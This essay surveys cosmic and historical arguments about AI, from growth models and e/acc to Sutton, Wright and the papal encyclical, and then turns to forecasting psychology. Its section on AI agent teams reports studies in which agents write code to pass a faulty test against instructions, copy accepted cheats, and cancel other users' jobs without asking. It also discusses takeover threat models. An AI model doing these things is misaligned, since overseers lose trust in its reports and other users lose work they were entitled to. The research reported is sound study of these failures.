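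The argument that AI could cause it starts from Kremer's loop, in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas and so produced more output. The demographic transition broke the loop because people stopped having more children as they got richer. But if AI systems can do research, more output can buy more computers to run more of them, and their ideas can raise output again without population growth.

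Whether this produces a singularity depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let A be the stock of ideas, R the number of researchers, human or artificial, and β a measure of the difficulty:

growth rate of A = c × R / A^β

If R is fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises. Now suppose that R grows in proportion to output, and output in proportion to A. Then

growth rate of A = c × A^(1 − β)

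where c is a different constant. If β is below 1, growth accelerates toward a finite date. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, growth slows down even with all the extra researchers. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated β at about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. On those figures, AI researchers could set off an explosion in chip design but not, by research alone, in the whole economy.

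AI might also do work other than research. If machines could do every kind of work, including building more machines, output could grow as fast as they could copy themselves, and new ideas would add to that growth. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that this could plausibly raise world economic growth to 30 per cent a year before 2100. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had pointed out a few years earlier that an economy can be held back by whatever is essential and hard to improve. Much therefore depends on the last few tasks that machines cannot do or speed up. For example, if AI does 95 per cent of the work of developing a drug but testing its safety in patients still takes two years, the drug takes at least two years.

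Even if Davidson is right, the old dates are no more reliable. Von Foerster's 2026 and Roodman's 2047 are based on how fast people had children and shared ideas over thousands of years. A new acceleration would depend on how fast companies can build chips and power stations, which can't be estimated from ancient population figures.

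## Cosmic arguments in the AI debate, 2022 to 2026

Several prominent people in the current AI debate still argue from the history of the universe, though few rely on curves fitted to ancient population figures. Unlike Modis and Korotayev, they want companies, governments or churches to treat AI differently now, so they have to argue from "this tends to happen" to "this is good". David Hume complained in 1740 that writers often take that step without explaining it.

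### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 among people who wanted faster AI development and less regulation. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord, based it on physics. In 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. His company, Extropic, aims to build AI hardware that exploits thermodynamics. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* puts the company's early funding at $14.1 million.

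The argument begins with matter that receives a steady supply of energy, as the Earth does from the Sun. Such matter supposedly rearranges itself to capture more energy and disperse it as heat. In this account, living things do this well because they copy themselves, and intelligence helps them find more energy. Companies and markets are larger organisms that do the same. Proponents conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which more energy is captured and dispersed, and that people should follow the "will of the universe" and let markets develop AI freely, even if the resulting minds are not human.

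Jezos and bayeslord credit the physics to Jeremy England, who was at MIT when he did the work. In 2013 England calculated how much heat something must release to copy itself. If the internal order of the parts is left out, the result is

heat per copy ≥ kT × ln(g / δ)

where g is the rate of copying, δ is the rate at which copies fall apart, T is the temperature and k is a constant of physics. One of his examples is an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour and lasts about four years. The ratio g/δ is about 35,000, so each copy must release at least 10.5 kT. DNA lasts about 30 million years, so copying it equally fast must release at least 26 kT. This is only a minimum, and it doesn't follow that things which release more heat copy themselves faster. A kettle releases far more heat than a bacterium and has no offspring.

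England's later idea, *dissipative adaptation*, comes closer to supporting e/acc's argument. It compares two arrangements that a system might reach while it is supplied with energy from outside. Their relative chances depend on how much energy each arrangement stores, how easily the system can reach it, and how much energy the system absorbs and disperses on the way. If the first two are equal, the third can make one arrangement exponentially more likely. The e/acc version omits this condition and replaces the energy dispersed along the way with the energy the resulting arrangement will go on to use. In 2021 Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues put small flapping robots in a ring and found that they settled into the patterns in which their flapping jostled them least, which is hard to describe as a tendency to capture more energy.

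England's work may help explain how lifelike order begins, but it does not show that the universe favours intelligence or stock markets. Even the sympathetic Turing Church article predicts that explaining life and consciousness will require new physics.

Jezos and bayeslord also draw on biology to argue against regulation. Ronald Fisher's theorem of natural selection implies that average fitness rises faster when individuals differ more in fitness, so the two want to keep variety high. Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three. The average is 2 in this generation and 2.5 in the next, when three-quarters are of the more fertile kind. But fitness here means only the number of offspring, so the average would rise just as fast if the more fertile kind were parasites.

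*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* uses the phrase "the will of the universe", which treats what tends to happen as good. A reader replied in a comment with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. Jezos and bayeslord do offer one argument that the outcome will be worth having. They say people need not fear a future of clever machines with no inner life, because such "zombie" minds would lose out to conscious ones. But bacteria have thrived for over three billion years without, as far as anyone knows, being conscious.

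Their stronger argument is that no regulator can understand a whole economy well enough to steer it. Economists have made that case for decades without appealing to thermodynamics. It works best where people can recover from their mistakes, and the two sides disagree about whether people could recover from a mistake with advanced AI.

### Andreessen's upward spiral

The American investor Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists Jezos, bayeslord, Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly among its "patron saints". In *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, Jones (2023) highlighted its vision of 50 billion people settling other planets and its line "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us". Andreessen gave no date for reaching 50 billion, and the United Nations expects the population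 to level off at about 10 billion.

In his manifesto, Andreessen describes markets and technology as a machine that spirals upward forever. He also calls for deliberate acceleration "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", but a law of nature would hold without anyone's effort. If growth depends on people choosing to pursue it, they may also choose its speed and direction.

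Andreessen argues that growth is good because it is the source of nearly everything people value. William Nordhaus, the economist who tested for an approaching singularity, estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else, which is a real way for technology to do good. But the estimate leaves out harm to people who neither make nor buy the product, such as damage to the climate. Andreessen also wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths and that this was a form of murder. The same reasoning would apply to any deaths that AI causes, which he didn't count.

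Andreessen denied being a utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and one of the manifesto's headings is "Not Utopia, But Close Enough".

### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton has better scientific credentials than anyone else who makes this kind of argument. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that AI, or people augmented by it, will succeed humanity as it is now:

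1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people disagree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. The first is weaker than it looks, because countries that agree on little else have kept the number of nuclear powers to nine. The fourth fits the history of humans and chimpanzees, but fits that of human governments rather badly. The term "augmented humans" is so broad that almost any future with good AI would count as succession, including one in which ordinary people stay in charge and use very good software.

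None of the four steps implies that succession would be good. Sutton recognised this and told Patel that bad outcomes were possible. He then asked people to take "the point of view of the universe", from which he saw AI as the latest of four great stages, after dust, stars and life. The phrase comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who meant that one person's good matters no more than another's from that viewpoint, so the good of eight billion people would still count in full.

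Sutton has been more confident elsewhere. NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), a report of a lecture in Singapore, quotes him as expecting an "unalloyed good", although he thought superintelligent agents were several decades away. Sutton's *The future of AI* (2026), the abstract of a lecture in California, calls AI a stage that the universe is bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced" bravely and proudly. This moral argument rests entirely on inevitability, which is not enough to justify embracing something, since large earthquakes in California are also inevitable and people there respond by strengthening their buildings.

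Patel's best reply was that change comes in many kinds. A Russian who was unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was being proposed. He suggested that people try to give AI good values, as they do with children, without planning its whole life. Sutton partly agreed and added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". That principle is attractive but hard to reconcile with his claim that the change is inevitable, since people could not then refuse it.

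### The next merger

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior researcher at Google, sees AI as a partner joining humanity rather than a successor replacing it. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) he argues that life becomes more complex mainly through *symbiogenesis*, the merging of separate living things into a new one. The standard example is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies its energy, which descends from a bacterium that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago. He thinks human societies grew in a similar way, by combining people, crops, animals and machines. Language models learn from what people have written and depend on people for chips and electricity, so he sees them as the next addition to an existing collective intelligence.

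He has experimental evidence for part of this. In *Computational Life* (2024), he and his colleagues started with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. They repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and split it again. Almost nothing happened at first, but in about 40 per cent of runs, strings that could copy themselves eventually appeared and took over. This happened even without random mutations, which supports the idea that combining things can produce novelty. However, the programming language already had instructions for copying a byte, and no self-copying strings arose in another simple language.

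A merger is not always good for those who merge. Biologists use "symbiosis" for any close association between species, including the one between a tapeworm and its host. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion has descendants in nearly every complex cell on Earth, but it has lost almost all of its genes. Human mitochondria keep 37, whereas free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Agüera y Arcas can answer that partners who need each other have a reason to treat each other well, but that reason lasts only as long as the need. Mitochondria cannot leave the cell, and they pass to the next generation only if it reproduces, whereas a company can keep copying an AI model whether or not the model's users flourish.

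### Wright's condition

Robert Wright, who wrote *Nonzero*, follows Teilhard more directly than anyone else in the AI debate, and is also the most cautious of these writers about the outcome. He tentatively argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*, an essay from about 2023 in his Nonzero newsletter, that AI "is the crystallization of the noosphere". He reasons that a chatbot combines the writing of a great many people and, when asked about a historical event, gives roughly the answer they would reach if they voted. He therefore applies Teilhard's phrase "brain of brains" to the chatbot.

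The comparison fit the chatbots of 2023 better than it fits the models of 2026. A vote among mathematicians would not have solved the open problems that AI solved in 2026, because no mathematician knew the answers. Companies also train their models further to give the answers the companies prefer, and the people who wrote the training text have no say in this.

Wright suspects that evolution has some higher purpose, though he allows that the purpose could come from a blind process such as natural selection among universes. His practical argument doesn't depend on such a purpose. He thinks AI will turn out well only if the world moves at least somewhat toward a more unified political community and less hostility between nations. Teilhard and Vernadsky predicted unity, but Wright treats it as a condition that people may fail to meet, so he hardly has to assume that what tends to happen is good.

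Wright developed the argument in *The God Test* (June 2026). Scialabba (2026), reviewing the book for UnHerd, traces its reasoning back to *Nonzero*. The introduction to a *Scaling Laws* podcast about the book (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026) lists new forms of international governance and a wider moral outlook as requirements. Publishers Weekly's review calls the book "intriguing but unconvincing" and quotes Wright as seeing one path to "irreversible dystopia, even catastrophe" and another to a much better world. He told Fortune (2026) that the effects on work, politics and family life would be "an earthquake", a forecast that can't be scored without some idea of how much damage he meant.

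### Remain or become

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on workers' rights, *Rerum Novarum*. LaPresse (2026) quotes the new encyclical's statement that people have "an urgent duty to remain profoundly human" and that no machine will ever replace humanity in its splendour. Leo XIV describes the future as a choice, uses the Tower of Babel as his image of the wrong one, and does not claim that history is heading anywhere in particular.

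The Franciscan sister and theologian Ilia Delio objected to the word "remain". In her June 2026 column, *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, she praised the encyclical's concern for dignity and work but called its answer "too small". She argued that Leo treats human nature as finished and in need of guarding, whereas Teilhard saw it as still developing, partly through technology. If relationships make people what they are, as Leo holds, then in her view a vast new web of relationships may deepen them.

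She also disagrees with Leo about where God is. In her reading, his God acts on people from outside, and people who have learned to look for God outside themselves may end up looking in a chatbot. She thinks this explains why some turn to AI for counsel and even love, and she wants them to recover a sense of God within. Loneliness and convenience are simpler explanations, and she offers no evidence that believers in an external God use chatbots more than other people do.

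Delio's inference from evolution's direction to its goodness is clearest in a longer version of the essay, the Center for Christogenesis' *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, which warns that to fear the next threshold "is to fear where Christ is already drawing us". She reasons there that evolution has always crossed such thresholds, and that humans are what an earlier form became when it surpassed itself. Most earlier forms, however, died out. Delio keeps Teilhard's condition that people must also grow in love, without which she thinks convergence would lead to totalitarianism. She says she and Leo agree about the danger but differ about the remedy, which for him is governance and protection.

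Leo's "remain" implies that everyone already has full human dignity, so nobody can lose it by falling behind. She does not discuss this advantage. If people are still becoming human, some may seem further along than others, and Teilhard called those who wouldn't join in "cast-offs".

Other Catholics were divided. The Association of Catholic Priests' *Does 'Humanness' Evolve?* objected to her mixing "faint praise with radical criticism". William Eidle, a reader of the longer essay, thanked her for it but thought parts of the encyclical almost anticipate Teilhard. He also quoted Pope Francis's warm description of Teilhard, whom the Church had kept from publishing. In March 2025, Francis called Teilhard's attempt to talk with the sciences "partial and unfinished, but daring and inspiring".

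The table divides these positions into the four claims.

| | Direction | Date | Unity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e/acc | Intelligence captures ever more energy | None | Markets join people and machines into larger organisms | Assumed from the direction |
| Andreessen | Technology and wealth grow without end | None | Not claimed | Follows from growth |
| Sutton | Designed minds succeed evolved ones | Several decades | Cooperation, if nobody centralises control | Expected, though he admits it could fail |
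| Agüera y Arcas | Simpler systems merge into complex ones | None | People and AI form one intelligence | Rests on mutual dependence |
| Wright | Thought forms a planetary web | Under way | Needed but not promised | Only with unity |
| Leo XIV | Not claimed | None | Urged | Depends on what people choose |
| Delio | Consciousness converges | None | Minds join through technology | Only with love |

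None of the forecasters in the table has given a date that will settle the matter soon. But several expect minds to combine into something better than its parts, and researchers have begun to test this idea on a small scale with groups of AI agents.

### When agents work together

Groups of AI agents should unify easily. The cells of a body cooperate largely because they share their genes, and copies of one AI model are at least as similar to one another as those cells are.

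In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included one wrong test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Some agents worked alone, while others could read a record of their teammates' code, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. The figures come from several experiments on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

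| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| Record shows an accepted cheat that an audit later reversed | 68% |
| Record shows an accepted cheat | 94% |

The agents seem to have treated the label "accepted" as permission, since the same code spread much less without it. Agents could also see from the record how to cheat, which helps explain why a third of them copied code that a reviewer had nearly always rejected. Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, who could each see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

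Honest agents could slow this down by warning others. In one experiment with a single cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The experiments used only programming problems with a built-in temptation to cheat, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents would cheat in ordinary work.

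NUS also reports Sutton's view that people should improve the conditions AI works in rather than alter the AI itself. Vaid's results give this view some support, since the same model was honest or dishonest depending on one word in a file. But the choice of model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheats too and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Cheating is not the only way a group can fail. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost to 1,000 dollars a patient. Both were impossible together. Of the 100 test patients 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At 4,000 dollars for each of them and 500 for everyone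 else, the average is at least

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = 1,445 dollars

The agents had to choose between money and lives. A team of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases than a single agent running on the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so greater capability did not reliably widen or narrow it.

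Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Team members kept to their own parts of the program. They tested the whole program less often, noticed fewer missed patients, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but explained less on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined written safety goals with one agent responsible for safety who could change anyone's code. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams of other models may behave differently.

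Those agents had the same goals, whereas in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each agent served a different user, which is closer to the world Wright describes. In one of the paper's four settings, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. One Claude Opus 5 agent serving everybody achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they could not. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. Some OpenAI and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking, and the groups in which this happened usually scored higher, so a good total can hide bad treatment of individuals.

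More communication did not always help, either. In a simulated clinic, agents running on Claude Opus 5 tried to find urgent appointments for patients. They succeeded 81 per cent of the time when they could only read shared patient notes and the calendar, and 70 per cent when they could also message each other directly. Better instructions, such as never to put off an urgent patient with a later date, raised the messaging team's success to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a single agent serving every patient.

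The unanimity Teilhard hoped for can itself be a problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine jobs were waiting to run in two places, one with room for six and the other for two. In all 24 runs in which the agents shared news of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger place, so only six jobs got done and a quarter of the total capacity went unused. One remedy was to give each agent a private random number and send those with a number below 0.22, about two in nine on average, to the smaller place.

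Most of these failures had fairly simple remedies, so they don't show that groups of AIs must work badly. They do count against the e/acc advice to let the whole system "dynamically adapt by itself", because the remedies that worked were usually a leader, a clear rule or a better procedure that someone had designed. A defender of e/acc could fairly answer that none of these groups had prices. If the researchers' agents had bid for the computing budget, important jobs might have received it without anyone in charge, though someone would still have had to set up the auction and decide how much each agent could spend.

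## What belief in a direction does to confidence about AI

People who forecast from one big idea tend to be surer of themselves than they should be. The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019) describes how he asked 284 academics, officials and journalists for roughly 28,000 predictions about politics and economics between 1984 and 2003. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10 for how likely it was. (Counting the three ratings separately probably explains the figure of 82,361 predictions that PaperBackSwap and others give.)

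The experts did only slightly better than someone who treated the three outcomes as equally likely, and worse than a simple rule of assuming the recent past would continue. They were also overconfident. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not.

Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while "foxes" know many small things and distrust grand ideas. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that foxes did better on both *calibration* (things they called 80 per cent likely happened about 80 per cent of the time) and *discrimination* (they gave higher chances to things that happened than to things that didn't). The worst forecasters were hedgehogs making long-range predictions in their own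 field.

Anyone who derives the future of AI from a law of history is almost by definition a hedgehog. But Tetlock's questions were mostly about politics a few years ahead, and Moravec forecast the price of computing very well from a single trend. Hedgehogs also foresee some dramatic changes that foxes miss, though the Long Now Foundation (2007), summarizing a talk by Tetlock, notes that these successes come with many wild predictions that fail.

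### Just in time to live forever

A popular explanation for confident dates is that people predict what they hope to live to see. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law. Henry Adams would have been 83 in 1921, the year he expected thought to reach its limit. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029, and FM-2030 chose the year of his hundredth birthday.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Their collection of predictions went back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 of these. Only 12, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side, 18 per cent would fall in that eleven-year window anyway. If the law held,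 young people would also predict much longer waits than old people, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. The cases that fit the law are probably just the ones people remember.

Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 per cent of the predictions they classed as expert put AI 16 to 25 years away. That is near enough to make the work seem important but too far off for anyone to be proved wrong soon. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

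Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts and non-experts made the same predictions. Katja Grace showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) that they had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

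| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from small samples. They also can't show whether working on general AI makes people hopeful or hopeful people choose to work on it, though both seem likely.

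Armstrong and Sotala had a better argument for distrusting predicted dates for AI, and the spreadsheet error does not affect it. Experts learn to predict well if they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback on the date of human-level AI. They also separated progress by "grind", which is fairly predictable, from progress by "insight", which is not. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis. They thought the problem's age hinted that nobody was close to solving it. AI helped to prove it fourteen years later.

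### Progress as a comfort

Belief in progress may also be comforting. The Dutch psychologist Bastiaan Rutjens proposed that people who feel they have lost control of their lives turn to the idea that humanity will gain control later. He made this proposal in a chapter of *Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012), which was based on a 2010 paper he wrote with two colleagues. For background, he drew on the philosopher John Gray, who regards faith in progress as a replacement for religion.

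In the first experiment, students recalled a recent event they either could or could not control. They then read a short essay arguing that human progress is an illusion, and rated its author on a scale from 1 to 9. Students who had recalled a loss of control gave an average rating of 4.4, and the others gave 5.6. A second experiment ruled out that people who feel powerless dislike critical essays in general. Students who had thought about an uncontrollable future were harsher on the critic of progress, but no harsher on a critic of the Dutch railways.

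Rutjens also compared 25 students on an aeroplane with 18 on a campus. The passengers felt less in control and believed more in progress, though people who fly may differ from people who don't. In the last experiment, 43 students drew lines showing how they expected the world to change by 2100. Those reminded of a loss of control drew moral progress rising by 6.8 millimetres, out of a possible 18 or so, while the others drew a rise of 1.1. Both groups expected a great deal of technological progress. The reminder therefore had the most effect on expectations of moral progress, which has the least evidence behind it and which a forecast of benevolence depends on.

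These experiments deserve only modest trust. The groups were small, most participants were young women at Dutch universities, and several of the differences were barely statistically significant. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues repeated a closely related, well-known experiment in which losing control had made people believe more in a controlling God. They tested 829 people in two countries and found no effect.

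Comfort can also make people do less. In four experiments in *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014), people who read that science was advancing rapidly then behaved in a less environmentally friendly way. If that extends to AI, which nobody has shown, people who trust progress to solve the problem of controlling AI may put less effort into solving it.

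### "Likely" and "inevitable"

Fisher and Severini, the political scientists who traced how Vinge's argument changed, argue instead that people disagree about AI mainly because they hold different views of history, not because some know more about computers. They use *transformationalist* for anyone who expects AI to change society profoundly, whether that person welcomes the change or dreads it. A *strong* transformationalist, such as Kurzweil, thinks the change is inevitable. A *weak* one, such as Nick Bostrom, thinks it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is possible. Weak sceptics such as Modis also forecast decades ahead but fit a different curve, while strong sceptics think such forecasts are not worth making.

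According to Fisher and Severini, three questions separate the camps:

1. Can something that isn't alive be intelligent, and how would anyone know?
2. How far ahead can people sensibly predict technology?
3. Will innovation speed up, continue at a steady pace or stagnate?

They picture the third question as a race between new ideas and new bottlenecks. Strong transformationalism is a demanding position because it requires certainty about the hopeful answer to all three questions.

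Fisher and Severini overstate the case when they say that science cannot settle these questions. People can argue forever about whether a machine that proves theorems is "really" intelligent, but it changes mathematics either way. Economists can also measure whether growth is speeding up, although only after a delay.

Their most important point is that a belief in inevitability can help to make itself true. Suppose a company thinks the world would be better off if nobody built a certain AI. Let r be the chance that a rival builds it anyway, B the benefit if nobody does, and C the cost to the company of letting a rival get there first. Holding back makes sense if

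(1 − r) × B > r × C, which gives r < B / (B + C)

If B is nine times C, the company should hold back as long as r is below 0.9. If r is 1, it should never hold back, however large B is. Calling an outcome "inevitable" rather than "very likely" can therefore reverse the decision, even when the evidence for the two claims is almost the same.

Sam Altman reasoned this way in May 2015, when he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. But other things besides belief in a rival also drive a race. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to having one, but Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the project for that reason.

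Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies only whether people read that AI is inevitable. The closest ones vary whether AI sounds good or bad. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that Americans who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that good news about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation.

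In 2012 Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons told people about a new, lower speed limit. People who thought it was certain to come into force came to favour it, while those who thought it might still fail resented it. AI is a much bigger matter, and many people expect it to develop in ways they do not want. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, about half of respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards, but only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for regulation, so its choice of questions may have affected the results.

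### Do surveys inherit the singularity?

Fisher and Severini suspect that expert surveys pass on singularitarian assumptions in a more respectable form. Their example is the survey Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents had attended conferences run by the survey's authors.

The survey reports its results by group. People from a conference on general AI gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. The most-cited AI researchers, who were not recruited through the authors' conferences, gave an even chance by 2050. Selection therefore accounts for a difference of about ten years, but it doesn't explain why the most-cited researchers also expected human-level AI by the middle of the century.

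The wording of the question seems to affect forecasts about AI far more than belief in a direction does, although the whole field may have absorbed that belief, which is hard to test. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their overall answer was 2047 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for when machines could fully take over every occupation. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so a shared belief about where history is heading doesn't explain the 69-year gap.

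If experts had inherited too much faith in acceleration, as Fisher and Severini suspect, their forecasts should also have predicted advances too early. But one important advance came sooner than forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. If the chance was the same in each of the fifteen years, that is about 6 per cent a year. About a year later, AI helped to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. This is not what we would expect if Fisher and Severini were right, though a single surprise can't show that experts are too cautious in general.

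### What a correct forecast is worth

Readers can also become overconfident in one of an author's claims by giving too much weight to the author's success with another. They can use probability theory to work out how much that success should raise their confidence.

Imagine an author who forecast both a worldwide network and a benevolent outcome. Suppose, before checking anything, that there is a 10 per cent chance that the author has real insight into the long run. An author with insight would get the network right 80 per cent of the time. One without it would do so 40 per cent of the time, because cables were already spreading. By Bayes' rule, the chance of insight after a correct forecast is

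(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18 per cent

Suppose that authors with insight are right about benevolence 60 per cent of the time and other authors 30 per cent of the time. Before anyone checked the network forecast, the chance that the benevolent forecast was right was 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 33 per cent. After the network forecast's spectacular success, the chance is 0.18 × 0.6 + 0.82 × 0.3, or about 35 per cent, an increase of two points.

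| What the reader learns | Chance of insight | Chance that the benevolent forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 33% |
| The author was right about the network | 18% | 35% |
| The same, but only 5% of authors without insight would have been | 64% | 49% |
| The author was right about the network and wrong about peace | 11% | 33% |
| The author is famous only because the network forecast came true | 10% | 33% |

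The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A correct forecast strongly supports the other claim only if it was hard to make and the skill behind it carries over to that claim. The fourth row resembles Tesla's case and assumes that authors are as good at forecasting peace as benevolence. In that row, one failed forecast about peace nearly cancels the effect of the successful forecast. The last row assumes that people would have heard of an author only if the author had been right, so they learn nothing from the success.

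In the table, the network serves only as evidence about the author. A network could also directly make a good outcome more likely, but there has been little sign of that in thirty years of the internet.

### Doom and disbelief

A forecast that AI will kill everyone also treats the future as destiny. It has a direction, sometimes a date, and an outcome that is said to follow from the nature of intelligence, so it needs the same tests. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google to warn about AI, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists largely to temperament. Fisher and Severini quote him describing himself as "mildly depressed".

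In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided one such forecast into steps, much as this history divides the hopeful ones. He gave six conditions for a catastrophe by 2070, including that people can build powerful AI agents, that they have strong reasons to do so, and that the agents seek power on a scale that disempowers humanity. He then multiplied the chances:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 per cent

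He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, objected that survival also requires several steps. People must notice the danger, agree about it, find a solution and apply it in time, and multiplying the chances of each step would make survival look unlikely. Soares is right that a long list of steps can make anything seem improbable.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional. They want people to stop trying to build superhuman AI, so they cannot think that building it is inevitable. They are confident that building it would kill everyone, a claim no experiment can yet test. Other pessimists change their minds as evidence comes in. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that two people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that can end in human extinction,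 moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, so they did not treat the dates as fixed.

Sceptics have been overconfident too. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that learning from humans "will not lead to better than human performance". Fisher and Severini cited this in January 2025 as a reason to think that self-improving AI might be a mirage. By then, companies had begun to train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, as well as on human writing, and in 2026 AI solved problems that no mathematician had solved.

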